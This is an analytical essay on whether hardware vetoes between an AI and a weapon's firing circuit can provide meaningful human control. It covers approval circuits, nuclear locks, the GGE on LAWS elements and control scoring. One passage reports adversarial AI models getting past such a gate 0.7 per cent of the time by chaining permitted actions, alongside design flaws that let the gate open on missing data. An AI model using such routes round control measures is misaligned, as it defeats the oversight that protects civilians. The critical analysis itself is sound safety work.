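Multiplying failure rates works only if the failures are independent. Suppose two safety features each fail once in 1,000 uses. If they are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. But if a shared cause, such as heat, accounts for a tenth of each feature's failures, they fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often. Engineers do not always foresee a shared cause, or even what will make a single component fail. Redington recalls certified components that failed because someone had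 marked them "pass".

Fuze standards have a long record of protecting the people who store, carry and fire munitions. They do not address the danger that people fear in autonomous weapons, because once a munition is safely away from its users, the fuze is supposed to let it explode regardless of who it will hit.

### Requiring approval or allowing a stop

The condition above requires approval. A designer who only wants to let people stop an attack would replace A with "no stop signal has arrived", or ¬S:

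F = R ∧ ¬S ∧ P ∧ T ∧ N

The two circuits need almost the same parts but behave differently when the officer does nothing. In the first weapon, A is 0, so the weapon stays blocked. In the second, S is 0, so ¬S is 1 and the weapon can fire.

Approval leaves a record of who permitted the attack and when, and an attack cannot happen because someone missed a message. But approval takes time, which a crew facing an incoming missile may not have, so a stop design suits close defence better. A designer can also combine the two by requiring an authorisation that the officer can later withdraw.

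The expiry time matters as much as the choice between the designs. One officer may look at a current image of the target and authorise a single attack with a code that lasts ten seconds. Another may sign a three-hour authorisation for attacks on any radar in a district. The circuit registers A = 1 in both cases. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems (2020)* distinguishes control that people design in before an engagement from the "finger on the button" during it. A three-hour authorisation is mostly control designed in beforehand, even though the circuit requires approval.

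### Losing the link

The expiry time of an authorisation determines whether an approval circuit makes the weapon safe soon after the radio link fails or leaves it armed. If the authorisation lasts two seconds and the officer's console keeps renewing it, the weapon becomes safe within two seconds of losing the link. If the authorisation lasts three hours, the weapon stays armed until the three hours are over, even if the link is jammed.

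Rocket ranges have detailed rules for a similar problem. A flight termination system ends the flight of a rocket or drone that has become dangerous, by destroying it, cutting its thrust or making it unable to glide. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which American test ranges use, requires the system to work independently of the vehicle's other systems and to have its own primary power source. Designers may add a fail-safe that terminates the flight if the voltage stays too low, or an expected radio signal is missing, for longer than a set time. To prevent one faulty receiver from destroying a healthy rocket, they can also connect two receivers so that, while both fail-safes are on, neither receiver terminates the flight until both have detected a problem.

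Such a system must have a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating this by trials alone would take 2,995 consecutive successes, since 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just below 0.05. No one launches that many rockets for a test, and the standard instead treats the requirement as met if engineers follow its design rules, test the components and check the whole system before flight.

Until 2017, a human operator watched each American rocket and destroyed it if it strayed. That year, a SpaceX Falcon 9 became the first to fly with a fully automated system for this, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*. The system compares the rocket's flight with rules that people wrote before launch.

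According to NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024), flight termination systems for uncrewed rockets are generally designed to destroy the vehicle if they develop a fault, because that is usually safer than doing nothing. On a crewed rocket, no single fault may cause the vehicle to be destroyed, and the crew may need time to escape first.

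Weapons differ in the same way. A munition searching for radars should hold its fire when the link fails. The worst military result is usually a missed target, whereas a ship's gun that holds its fire may let a missile hit the ship. There is therefore a case for keeping the gun armed, particularly over open sea, where the perimeter can exclude most civilians. If the veto blocks a gun, it simply does not fire, but a munition cannot stay in the air forever, so the designer still has to decide where it comes down and how to make the explosive harmless.

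### One approver or two

Nuclear weapons are the main precedent for requiring more than one person to act. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president has authorised it, and never otherwise. A lock helps prevent an unauthorised detonation but can also block an authorised one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff raised this objection around 1960, arguing that no single device could improve both safety and readiness.

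In the spring of 1961, Sandia National Laboratories presented Congress with a prototype electromechanical lock, then called a "proscribed action link". Military leaders disliked the word "proscribed", which means "prohibited", and changed the name to "permissive action link", according to doc.surf's *permissive action link*. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe.

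The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a lock that needs two different codes at nearly the same time, so that one person cannot arm the weapon alone. The lock works with other protections. Citizendium's *Weak link-strong link* describes a barrier around the firing system that keeps out stray electrical signals. Strong links in the barrier open only for particular signals. One of these comes from an authority above the crew, and others come from a crew of at least two. Designers put two sets of links in series and build them very differently to avoid a shared fault.

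No nuclear weapon is known to have detonated without authorisation. The locks contributed to this record, but so did guards, crew procedures and other safety devices. An article in War on the Rocks says that American safeguards concentrate on preventing use before the president has authorised it, and argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. An engineer can reduce a similar risk in a conventional weapon by making each authorisation expire quickly and cover only one attack.

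One reason to require two approvers is that they should let through fewer bad attacks than one would. If each officer approves 5 per cent of bad attacks, and they judge independently, both will approve only 0.25 per cent. But officers who look at the same misleading picture will often make the same mistake, so the real improvement may be much smaller. Requiring two people also makes legitimate attacks harder. If the weapon can reach each officer 90 per cent of the time, and the two links fail independently, it can reach both only 81 per cent of the time.

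*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) applies lessons from nuclear weapons to forces that may one day consist largely of AI systems. Torges expects commanders to welcome authentication because it keeps outsiders from taking over their weapons. They have less reason to accept a second approver, because that restricts the commanders themselves. He also recommends limiting how much of a force any one compromised part can reach, and avoiding weaknesses shared by the whole force. By that reasoning, thousands of drones should not depend on one signing key.

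### Fixing the limits or changing them in flight

If the limits are fixed before launch, nobody can loosen them under pressure during the mission. FractonicMind's *A Ternary Logic Hardware Proposal for Democratic AI Governance*, a self-published design, argues that limits should be built into hardware because an organisation can edit a written policy whenever it becomes inconvenient. Its example is Google, which removed a ban on weapons and surveillance uses from its AI principles in February 2025. But a fixed limit can become wrong while a weapon is in the air, for example if two governments agree to a ceasefire or refugees enter the permitted area.

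*Hardware, Architecture, and the Final Gate* (Reichwein, 2026) describes a way to change limits safely. The circuit loads the new limits into a spare memory slot, checks them and then switches to them in one step. If the transmission is incomplete or invalid, the circuit discards it and keeps the old limits. Reichwein reports that only 12 per cent of these transmissions succeeded under heavy jamming, and acknowledges that a swarm might then fight under obsolete rules of engagement.

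A reasonable compromise is to make the limits easier to narrow than to widen. The designer could fix the largest permitted area before launch and let an officer shrink it in flight but not enlarge it. A short authorisation period also helps in the worst cases, such as a ceasefire, because the permission soon expires even if no message gets through.

A veto needs a separate rule for restoring permission. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, warns of "permission flapping", in which a weapon repeatedly gains and loses permission because a reading hovers around a threshold. It recommends reducing the weapon's permissions as soon as a mandatory condition fails, and using hysteresis, an engineering technique that sets different thresholds for switching off and on. A drone that drifts over the boundary could lose permission at once but regain it only after flying 100 metres back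 inside.

Someone outside the unit using a weapon also has to approve any change to the weapon's limits. On American test ranges, safety staff from outside the launch programme similarly operate the flight termination consoles and have the final say on whether a design meets the standard.

### Handing control to a simpler system

The closest precedent for putting a simple check around a complicated program is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It keeps a simple, verified controller on standby while the complicated program runs the machine. Engineers work out the set of states from which the simple controller can still recover, such as the combinations of height, speed and angle at which an aircraft can still pull up. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves that set. If the switch takes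 half a second, the monitor has to act while every state the machine could reach within that time is still recoverable.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which it began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, is similar to this design and has worked well. A computer continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb, and then gives back control. Its designers wanted it to intervene only after a pilot in control would have pulled up, because pilots would not accept a system that kept interrupting them. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer credited it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in hard turns.

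That record is good evidence that people will accept an automatic override if it rarely intervenes unnecessarily, and that it can work in real flight. But the override solves an unusually clear problem, because the ground is at a known height, nobody wants to hit it, and the aircraft's instruments measure everything the decision requires. Although a veto on firing performs a simpler action, since it only has to keep a switch open, no instrument can measure everything that makes an attack lawful.

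### What a proof covers

A witness told the UK Parliament that there were no clearly proven methods for testing non-deterministic weapons, because repeating a test may give a different result. A deterministic gate avoids much of this problem, and its final stage has only 32 combinations to test.

The smaller tests behind the five letters have too many possible inputs to try one by one. If the circuit reads a 64-bit position and a 32-bit clock, there are 2⁹⁶ combinations, and a machine trying a billion per second would need more than two trillion years. Engineers therefore use formal verification, in which software proves mathematically that a design satisfies a stated property for all possible inputs.

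The most important property of a veto is that its output is never 1 unless R, A, P, T and N are all 1. A circuit that never lets anything through also has this property, so the engineer needs to prove a second one, for example that the output becomes 1 within ten microseconds when all five conditions hold. Soldiers would soon stop trusting a gate that lacked the second property.

Both proofs are about a model of the circuit, so they do not show that the factory built the chip correctly, that it will survive heat and vibration, or that current cannot reach the detonator by another route. Engineers check for these problems through inspection and physical testing, as they do for fuzes. The proofs also cannot show that the engineer wrote the right condition or that the officer entered the right perimeter.

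A proof also cannot establish that the inputs are true. It can show that the weapon fires only when its position reading is inside the permitted area, but a faulty receiver or a deceptive signal can produce such a reading when the weapon is outside. The Range Commanders Council requires an autonomous termination system to use at least two independent tracking sources, and does not allow a single failure to produce undetectable false data. These measures make false inputs less likely, but the evidence that they work comes from engineering tests, not from the proof about the logic.

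Instruments can measure position, time and count. If a receiver is accurate to 10 metres, the designer can draw the electronic boundary at least 10 metres inside the real one. A clock may drift by a known amount, and a counter can be exact.

"Combatant" is not a quantity of this kind. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on whether they belong to an armed force, what they are doing, and whether they are trying to surrender. An image classifier may give a figure in a field a score of 0.94, and a deterministic circuit can reliably compare that score with a threshold. But the score is still the model's estimate, and the circuit does not make it more accurate.

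Suppose a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both fighters and civilians, and a drone uses it on 2,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters. The classifier correctly marks 95 of the fighters, but it also marks 95 of the 1,900 civilians as fighters. Half of the people the gate then treats as combatants are civilians, even though the gate worked as designed.

"Excessive harm" is harder to determine from sensor readings. Software can estimate how many people a blast would injure if it has good information about who is nearby. But the law requires comparing that harm with the attack's military advantage, which has no unit of measurement. A circuit can enforce a limit such as "no more than two expected civilian deaths", but a person has to choose the number, and the right number may be different for a lone radar than for a missile about to hit a city.

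### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to put the laws of war into such a layer. From 2007 he described an "ethical governor", software that sits between the weapon and the system proposing an attack, and can suppress the attack. He named it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast.

The governor first turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is in a cemetery". It then compares these with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Any violation blocks the attack. If there are no violations, the governor still blocks the attack unless at least one rule requires it, normally because of a mission order. Finally, it estimates the harm to civilians from each available weapon and way of aiming it, and looks for an option whose harm is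 acceptable given the target's military value. If it finds none, the weapon does not fire.

Arkin's group tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected the site. The test showed that software can apply a written prohibition when it has the relevant facts. But a mapped cemetery is an easy case, because its position is known in advance and a simple perimeter could also protect it.

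The first and last steps are the hardest. Someone or something has to recognise surrender and injury before a rule about them has any effect, and someone has to assign numbers to harm and military value before the software can compare them. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites work from 2020 that proposed an ethical governor to make autonomous weapons comply with humanitarian law but found several technical challenges unsolved. Arkin's broader argument, that machines might eventually behave better than soldiers, depends on solving them. The governor is also much larger than a five-input circuit, so it lacks some of the simplicity that makes a hardware veto attractive.

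### Published proposals for weapons

The published proposals for a deterministic veto on weapons offer much less evidence than the older precedents. An early one, *Humanitarian Algorithms (2014)*, describes a "safety switch" for lethal autonomy. One of its rules permits a pre-programmed attack, another calls for a human operator to carry out an attack that the law does not forbid, and a third blocks attacks that the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid. Some of its other rules, such as neutralising the weapon if it can no longer move, would be fairly easy to put into a circuit. But one lets the weapon start an attack after learning from observation that a target is hostile, and a veto by definition cannot initiate force.

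Reichwein's *Hardware, Architecture, and the Final Gate* describes a device closer to the one in this section and names weapon circuits as a use. A separate chip would sit between the AI and the machinery and physically block any action outside its stored limits. It would also block the action if it detected a fault or did not get agreement from its input channels in time.

Reichwein reports results from a prototype on a configurable chip, tested with simulated AI systems. The gate reached a decision in 1.38 microseconds. It wrongly blocked 1.9 per cent of legitimate actions in good conditions and 14 per cent under heavy jamming. When AI models trained to find weaknesses tried to reach a forbidden result through a series of individually permitted actions, they succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time. Reichwein acknowledges this as a limit of the design, but at that rate a million attempts would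 produce about 7,000 forbidden results. The document includes no test data, no detailed method and no results from an outside laboratory.

Some of the figures also look calculated rather than measured. Reichwein writes that a swarm of ten machines can carry out about 82 per cent of its legitimate joint actions, a swarm of 30 about 54 per cent, and a swarm of 50 about 36 per cent. These are almost exactly 0.98 raised to the powers of 10, 30 and 50, as expected if each machine independently blocked 2 per cent of actions. He recommends groups of eight to twelve machines to avoid this paralysis. But if each machine blocks 14 per cent of actions, his own figure for jamming, the same calculation leaves a group of eight able to complete about 30 per cent of its joint actions, and a group of twelve about 16 per cent.

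*Closing the Authorization Gap*, which followed a month later, offers mathematical proofs instead of test results. The first, that only authorised actions can take place, follows directly from the definition of the gate, which opens only for authorised states. Another is meant to show that human authority survives even if someone compromises the AI, but Reichwein uses "human authority" to mean limits that people have compiled into the hardware beforehand. He criticises human approval during operation for adding delay, and none of the gate's four tests requires a named person's permission, so the design lacks condition A.

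The paper's algebra can also let the gate open when information is missing. Each of the four tests returns one of four values, and the gate acts on the strictest. The value for insufficient information, which Reichwein describes as a "safe hold", ranks as the least strict. If the position is missing and the other three tests approve, the combined result is approval and the gate opens, unless the hardware has registered the missing position as a fault. This is the opposite of the last row of the truth table above. An engineer could correct it by ranking "unknown" with "prohibited", but the paper's design is an example of how a formal proof can be valid and still leave a dangerous case. Reichwein does say explicitly that the device does not interpret ethics or intent.

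Blycha and colleagues propose turning a mission plan into a legal instrument that software checks while the system runs. They list a formal specification, a threat model and empirical validation among the open questions.

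## Checking a veto against the requirements for human control

According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC told delegates in the last week of the Geneva negotiations that the measure on legal assessment under a chain of command is mainly about human judgement, while the limits on an attack, the locked mission settings and the means of deactivation are about control. A hardware veto can provide much of the control but almost none of the judgement, and it usually depends on the AI to apply the limit on the type of target.

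### The measures in the elements

The measures in the non-binding elements of September 2026 developed from five measures in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025. Those five involve eight separate tasks for an engineer.

| Measure | Can a circuit enforce it? | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the area | Yes, within the accuracy of the position reading | Choose the area and find out who is in it |
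| Limit the duration | Yes | Judge how long their information about the area will stay true |
| Limit the number of engagements (in the December draft, but not in the chair's last-week proposal) | Yes, for a single weapon | Decide what counts as one engagement and add up the limits across a group of weapons |
| Keep the system from materially changing its own mission settings | Yes, if the designer also locks the AI model | Approve the settings and any change to them |
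| Make deactivation possible | Largely, but a stop signal may not arrive | Notice in time that something is wrong |
| Limit the types of target | Only by relying on the AI's label, unless a separate sensor can measure something distinctive about the target | Find out how often the label is wrong |
| Make the effects foreseeable | Partly, by fixing where and when they can occur | Foresee what will happen within those limits |
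| Have a person assess the legal obligations | No, it can only record that someone claimed to have done so | Make the assessment |

If a circuit enforces the limit on engagements by counting releases, it will record one engagement when a single release scatters several submunitions, even though they cause several explosions. Ten drones limited to one attack each can also make ten attacks, because each drone counts only its own. The December draft treated the number of engagements as part of the "scale of the operation", so an assessor should look at all the weapons in the operation together.

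The draft specifically mentioned changes to mission settings through real-time machine learning. An AI that keeps learning in flight may start to recognise different objects as tanks while the stored area, deadline and count stay the same. A veto that protects only the stored limits would not prevent this. The designer can prevent such changes by making the model read-only and having the circuit compare a digital fingerprint of the software with one that a person approved before launch.

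The draft accepted self-deactivation as an alternative to a stop signal. A munition that nobody can reach by radio could therefore comply if a timer makes it inert after ten minutes, even though nobody could stop a mistaken attack before then.

A limit on target type is harder to enforce because something has to recognise the target. If the permitted list includes tanks and the AI labels a combine harvester as a tank, the circuit finds the label on the list and lets the current through. Shortening the list to objects that are military objectives by nature, as the ICRC wants, would not correct a wrong label. Radars are a partial exception, because a separate receiver can measure a signal's frequency and the interval between its pulses, and a fixed rule can compare these with the values for a known military radar. That check does not depend on the AI, although a decoy transmitter could pass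 it.

The effects of an attack do not have to be perfectly predictable. Singapore's delegate told the group that the legal standard is prospective and concerns a weapon's normal, intended or expected use. A veto helps limit how far the effects extend. If a munition can attack only inside one square kilometre, its blast can reach only slightly further, but the effects inside that area still depend on who is there.

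Assessing legal obligations is the requirement furthest from anything a circuit can do. A designer can require an officer to sign a statement that the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and the circuit can check the signature and the time, but it can't detect whether the officer weighed the harm before signing. If the console also saves the images on the screen and how long the officer looked at them, an investigator will have some evidence of how the officer reached the decision.

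The control measures are still worth having. New Zealand was concerned that compliance should carry through into action instead of stopping at a person's determination, and the ICRC agreed. A hardware veto is good at ensuring this, but only if someone has made a judgement for it to carry out. For example, if an officer concludes that an attack is lawful only west of a river and before noon, a veto holds the weapon to those limits even when the AI malfunctions.

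One of the main advantages of a veto is that engineers can replace the AI behind it without redoing the proof about the gate. The December draft also limited this advantage, because it called for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A new recogniser does this, so the weapon needs another legal review even if the proof is still valid. The draft also called for realistic testing and for training. The ICRC said the testing and reliability requirements in the July 2026 version are essential to making human control meaningful.

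### Whether a veto takes a weapon out of the definition

The elements define an autonomous weapon by what it can do, so a software setting that requires an operator's approval does not take a weapon out of the definition if someone can switch the setting off. But if fixed hardware prevents the weapon from firing until an officer has approved the particular target, there is a good argument that it cannot attack without an operator's intervention and so falls outside the definition.

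A weapon authorised to attack any radar in a district for three hours would still choose among the radars, so it would still fall within the definition as the chair interpreted it in the United Nations transcript. Under the December draft, a weapon likewise remained autonomous when a human operator set the parameters of its targets.

A manufacturer may therefore have reason to advertise a veto as a way to avoid the rules. Before accepting this claim, an assessor should check whether the circuit requires approval of each target and whether the military can order a version without it.

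### Article 36 and Roff and Moyes

Accounts of meaningful human control focus more on the person than the measures do. A circuit that needs a new authorisation for each attack can guarantee the positive action that Article 36 requires from a human operator, and its log records whose key approved the attack. A circuit that accepts one authorisation for four attacks does not ensure control over each attack, because the officer may have known nothing about some of the targets. Neither circuit gives the officer the information about the target's surroundings that Article 36 also requires.

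Roff and Moyes divided human control into four elements in their 2016 paper. The first is technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. The gate may be all of these while the weapon as a whole is not, because the AI decides what to attack and because predictability also depends on understanding the surroundings. They also recommend "graceful degradation", meaning that a system should fail in a way that prevents a catastrophe. A munition that holds its fire when its navigation receiver breaks does this. Transparency is harder to achieve. The gate can report which condition blocked an attack, but if an attack goes ahead, it can report only that all its conditions held, not why the AI selected the target.

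The user must also have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context. An engineer can explain a five-condition gate to an officer in a few minutes, which gives the officer some of the information about the technology. The officer still needs other sources for the context, such as recent images or a report from someone nearby.

A veto does better on timely action. Roff and Moyes say that a person must start using the technology while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and a short expiry time can enforce this. They accept that a later intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", and that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. A circuit that blocks a shot within microseconds fits this description. But they also write that human control seems to require action by a person, so an automatic intervention can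 add to what people do but cannot replace it.

The remaining element is accountability. A signed authorisation at least identifies who signed it, but it does not establish that blaming that person would be fair.

Roff and Moyes left open how far designers can program aspects of human control into a weapon. A veto partly answers this question, because it can keep a person's limits in force after launch, but the person has to set them.

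### Responding to reasons

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons ("tracking"), and its outcomes must be traceable to a person who understood what the system could do ("tracing"). *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the standard account.

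One way to test for tracking is to change a single fact and see whether the weapon still behaves as a conscientious commander would want. Suppose a commander is willing to attack a radar in an empty field. If the radar moves across a border, the commander no longer wants the attack, and the veto blocks it because the target is outside the perimeter. If a ceasefire begins at noon and the time window ends then, the veto also blocks any later attack. But if a school bus stops beside the radar, the commander would hold fire, and the weapon can still attack because the circuit's inputs haven't changed. The veto therefore tracks the commander's reasons about place and time but not the reason to spare the children.

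Adding sensors can extend the list of reasons. For example, the circuit could block the attack if a thermal camera detected more than a set number of people near the radar. The weapon would then usually respond to the bus, but only as reliably as the camera's software recognises people. The circuit would also block the attack if the people were the radar's own crew, whose presence does not make the attack unlawful.

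This account does not necessarily require someone to approve each attack, because a system that reliably responded to all the relevant reasons could satisfy the tracking condition without a person present. The account is therefore more open to automation than Article 36's, but the condition is very hard to meet because the reasons for not attacking are so varied.

To check tracing, an assessor can use the authorisation code to identify someone to question. That person needs to understand the whole weapon, not just the conditions of the gate. This includes knowing how often the AI mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher in the kind of terrain where the weapon will operate.

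Nayak and colleagues also cite Ekelhof, who located control across the whole targeting cycle rather than at the trigger. Intelligence officers, planners and legal advisers may all influence an attack long before the weapon is in the air. A veto acts only at the trigger, so an assessor who examines only the device will miss much of the control that people exercise and many of the places where it can fail.

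### Different control for different weapons

In a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue against a uniform rule for every weapon and use. Such a rule would treat a system that shoots down incoming rockets like one that picks its own targets in a populated area. They think milder forms of control may be enough to remove the ethical objections to certain defensive systems, and to other weapons in very limited surroundings. They also criticise a Dutch approach for letting a weapon act without human restraint after deployment, which they consider especially problematic where there are civilians.

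The case for a veto is strongest for a ship's gun defending against missiles over open sea. The circuit can allow the gun to fire only into an empty sector of sea, and only at objects flying a few metres above the water at several hundred kilometres an hour. Airliners do not fly that low at that speed. The captain decides when to switch the gun on, and few of the remaining decisions need a new moral judgement.

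A munition searching for vehicles near a town is a much worse case. Its perimeter may contain farms, roads and homes, and the relevant facts can change between launch and impact. If the only human act is the launch, adding a perimeter and a timer makes the Dutch approach safer but leaves it open to much of the same criticism.

A manufacturer therefore cannot reasonably certify that a veto provides meaningful human control in general. The certificate would have to specify the weapon, the targets and the surroundings. Even a familiar defensive gun can need a new assessment when armed forces move it. For example, the American C-RAM uses the naval Phalanx gun on land, where rounds and debris may fall on people instead of into the sea.

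Amoroso and Tamburrini's flexible approach gives a government that classifies its own weapons an incentive to call them defensive and describe their surroundings as simple. A uniform rule would be easier to enforce, but it might prohibit defences that save lives or be so weak that it permits almost anything. The flexible approach is more convincing than a uniform rule, provided that someone outside the unit using the weapon checks the classification.

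### A numerical score for control

Nayak and colleagues turn human control into a number. They designed their score for autonomous cyber weapons, but its five dimensions would also make sense for a drone. They are how well the state understands the system (U), how well it can predict the system's actions (P), whether it can override them (O), how much time it has to intervene (T) and whether it can audit decisions afterwards (A). Each dimension gets a mark from 0 to 1, and the total is a weighted average:

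score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

Nayak and colleagues scored eleven documented cyber operations that governments or analysts have attributed to states. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, got 0.44. Volt Typhoon, a long intrusion into US critical infrastructure, got the highest score of the eleven, 0.66. A hypothetical well-governed system got 0.91.

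The pass mark depends on the target:

pass mark = 0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and R is the minimum acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. Nayak and colleagues set R at 15, which no court has adopted. If π is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.875, and the hypothetical system passes. If the target is certainly civilian (π = 1), the pass mark rises to 0.98, and the hypothetical system also fails.

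Little evidence supports the weights. Override counts most because the European Union's AI Act requires a stop function for high-risk systems and guidance from the Red Cross treats the ability to abort as an important distinction. Nayak and colleagues also cite a study by Verdiesen and Dignum, in which panels from the military, foreign policy, industry and non-governmental organisations most consistently chose human oversight, predictability and accountability as important values. The study supports including those dimensions but does not imply that override should count three times as much as auditing. Nayak and colleagues found no published weights for their five dimensions and call their own "illustrative, not fitted".

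Another problem is that adding a veto and a log can nearly double the radar-hunting munition's score, even though nobody learns anything more about what is near the radar. Suppose that, without a veto, the munition gets 0.5 for understanding, 0.5 for prediction, 0 for override, 0.1 for time and 0 for auditing, which gives a total of 0.26. Under the published criteria, a veto with a stop link that jamming can block would raise the override mark to 0.5. A complete log, open to an outside reviewer, would raise the auditing mark to 1. The total would then be 0.51.

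With R at 15, the munition's total of 0.51 is enough to pass if π, the probability that a target is civilian, is no higher than about 0.33. Nayak and colleagues recognise that high marks on some dimensions can offset a low one. In their example, a system with full marks except for 0.60 on override totals 0.88, which exceeds the pass mark of 0.875, even though their reasoning requires about 0.93 for override. They therefore say that an assessor must also compare each dimension with its own minimum. The munition fails that check on override, and also on time if π is 0.33.

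The separate marks are more useful than the weighted total. An assessor can dispute a mark of 0.5 for override by asking how often jamming blocks the stop link, but there is no obvious way to settle whether override should have a weight of 0.30 or 0.20.

### Whether the concept is too vague to test

Critics might reply that this precision is misplaced because governments have never agreed on what meaningful human control is. Roff and Moyes themselves wrote that the word "meaningful" mainly indicates that the concept needs further collective definition. The December 2025 draft does not contain the word "meaningful". UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the final negotiating session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. If nobody can say what counts as meaningful control, a manufacturer may fairly ask how a weapon could fail to provide it.

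The boundary of meaningful control is unclear, as the critics say, but so are the boundaries of many useful legal standards. The proportionality rule forbids "excessive" harm without giving a number, and commanders still have to apply it. Some cases are also clear. If an officer approved an attack without any information about the target or its surroundings, Article 36 and Roff and Moyes would agree that the officer lacked meaningful control, even if they disagreed about how much information would have been enough.

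Concrete cases help with the harder judgements. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lopez Conte, 2026) provides realistic situations in which armed forces could use these weapons. According to UNODA, the compendium's publisher, UNIDIR, offered delegates four workshops with such scenarios and questions about humanitarian law during the last negotiating session. When two lawyers reach different conclusions about the same scenario, they can find out whether they disagree about the facts, the weapon or the law.

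An assessor can also replace the general question with several that have observable answers:

- Who chose the area, the time limit and the maximum number of attacks, and what did they know about the people inside the area?
- How old was that information when the weapon fired?
- In a realistic trial, what share of the objects that the AI flagged were not lawful targets?
- After an observer reports civilians near the target, how long does it take to make the weapon safe?
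- Which facts would make a commander call off the attack without causing the weapon to hold fire?

Answering these questions, even with better measurements, cannot settle whether judgement exercised before the launch is enough, as Israel holds, or whether humans must control each attack, as Article 36 argues. Roff and Moyes regard where to draw the line as a political decision rather than a purely technical one. An assessor should therefore state which standard they applied, because a weapon with a three-hour authorisation may meet Israel's standard but fail Article 36's.

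### An example with 500 vehicles

The question about false flags is especially important for a veto. Suppose a drone is searching for missile launchers in an area with 10 launchers, all lawful targets, and 490 lorries, tractors and cars. The AI flags 95 per cent of the launchers and 2 per cent of the other vehicles.

On average, it flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 launchers and 490 × 0.02 = 9.8 other vehicles. Of these 19.3 flags, about 51 per cent are false. Other vehicles outnumber launchers 49 to 1, so even a 2 per cent error rate produces many false flags.

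A veto that checks the area, the time and a limit of four engagements would let the drone's first four attacks through. If the drone attacks flagged vehicles in no particular order, about two of those attacks hit the wrong vehicle, and there is only about one chance in 20 that all four hit launchers.

| Arrangement | Average attacks on launchers | Average attacks on other vehicles | Share wrong |
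|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on engagements | 9.5 | 9.8 | 51% |
| Limit of four | 2.0 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Limit of one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 51% |
| Limit of four, in a smaller area with all 10 launchers and 50 other vehicles | 3.6 | 0.4 | 10% |

The limit of four caps the harm and prevents almost eight wrong attacks, which could save many lives. But the counter does not distinguish wrong attacks from correct ones, so it also prevents about as many correct attacks and leaves the error rate unchanged.

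The last row has a much lower error rate with the same AI and the same circuit. The AI still flags 9.5 launchers on average, but only 50 × 0.02 = 1 other vehicle. The error rate is lower because the person who drew the perimeter knew where the launchers were and excluded most of the civilian traffic. An equally small area in the wrong place might have contained no launchers, and then every flag would have been false.

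A better AI would also reduce the share of flags that are false. In the original area, that share would fall to about 5 per cent if the AI flagged only one in 1,000 of the other vehicles instead of one in 50. The assessor would need evidence that the one-in-1,000 rate holds where the drone will operate, since vehicles there may look different from those in the test. An officer who reviewed each flag might also reject some of the false ones, depending on the image quality and how carefully the officer looked.

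### Why passing a veto is different from authorisation

All four attacks in the example satisfied the veto's conditions. The circuit checked only that the drone was in the right area at the right time and had not used up its attacks. The check did not change the 49 per cent chance that a flagged vehicle was a launcher. If a military spokesperson later said that the system had "cleared" the targets, people might wrongly think that someone or something had found them lawful.

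Payment cards work in a similar way. A bank may automatically block purchases above a daily limit, but a purchase below the limit could still be fraudulent, so the absence of a block does not show that the cardholder agreed to the purchase.

A hardware veto can block an attack only for reasons that someone has built into it, whereas a person asked to authorise the attack can also refuse for a reason that no designer anticipated, such as an ambulance stopping beside the launcher or soldiers climbing out with their hands up.

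The difference matters most when the facts are uncertain. Under the first Additional Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as a civilian. A veto with no input for civilian status can let the attack proceed despite this doubt, because the doubt doesn't change its output.

Adding an authorisation code to the circuit helps, but the assessor must look at what the officer permitted. Suppose the officer signed one authorisation for up to four attacks on launchers anywhere in the area. If the drone then attacked a farmer's lorry by mistake, the circuit would still register a valid authorisation, although the officer had never seen the lorry or intended to attack it. The officer permitted the use of the weapon and accepted some risk of error, but made no decision about that vehicle.

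This gap is smaller when the authorisation is short and covers a single attack on one vehicle that the officer has just seen in a current image. The officer may still have accepted the AI's suggestion without examining the image.

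## Testing whether the person who approves a strike is exercising judgement

A veto that waits for human approval stops a bad strike only if the approving officer refuses it. An assessor therefore needs to know how often the officer would refuse a bad target. Experiments and past accidents give some idea of this, and a unit can test its own officers.

### How approval becomes a formality

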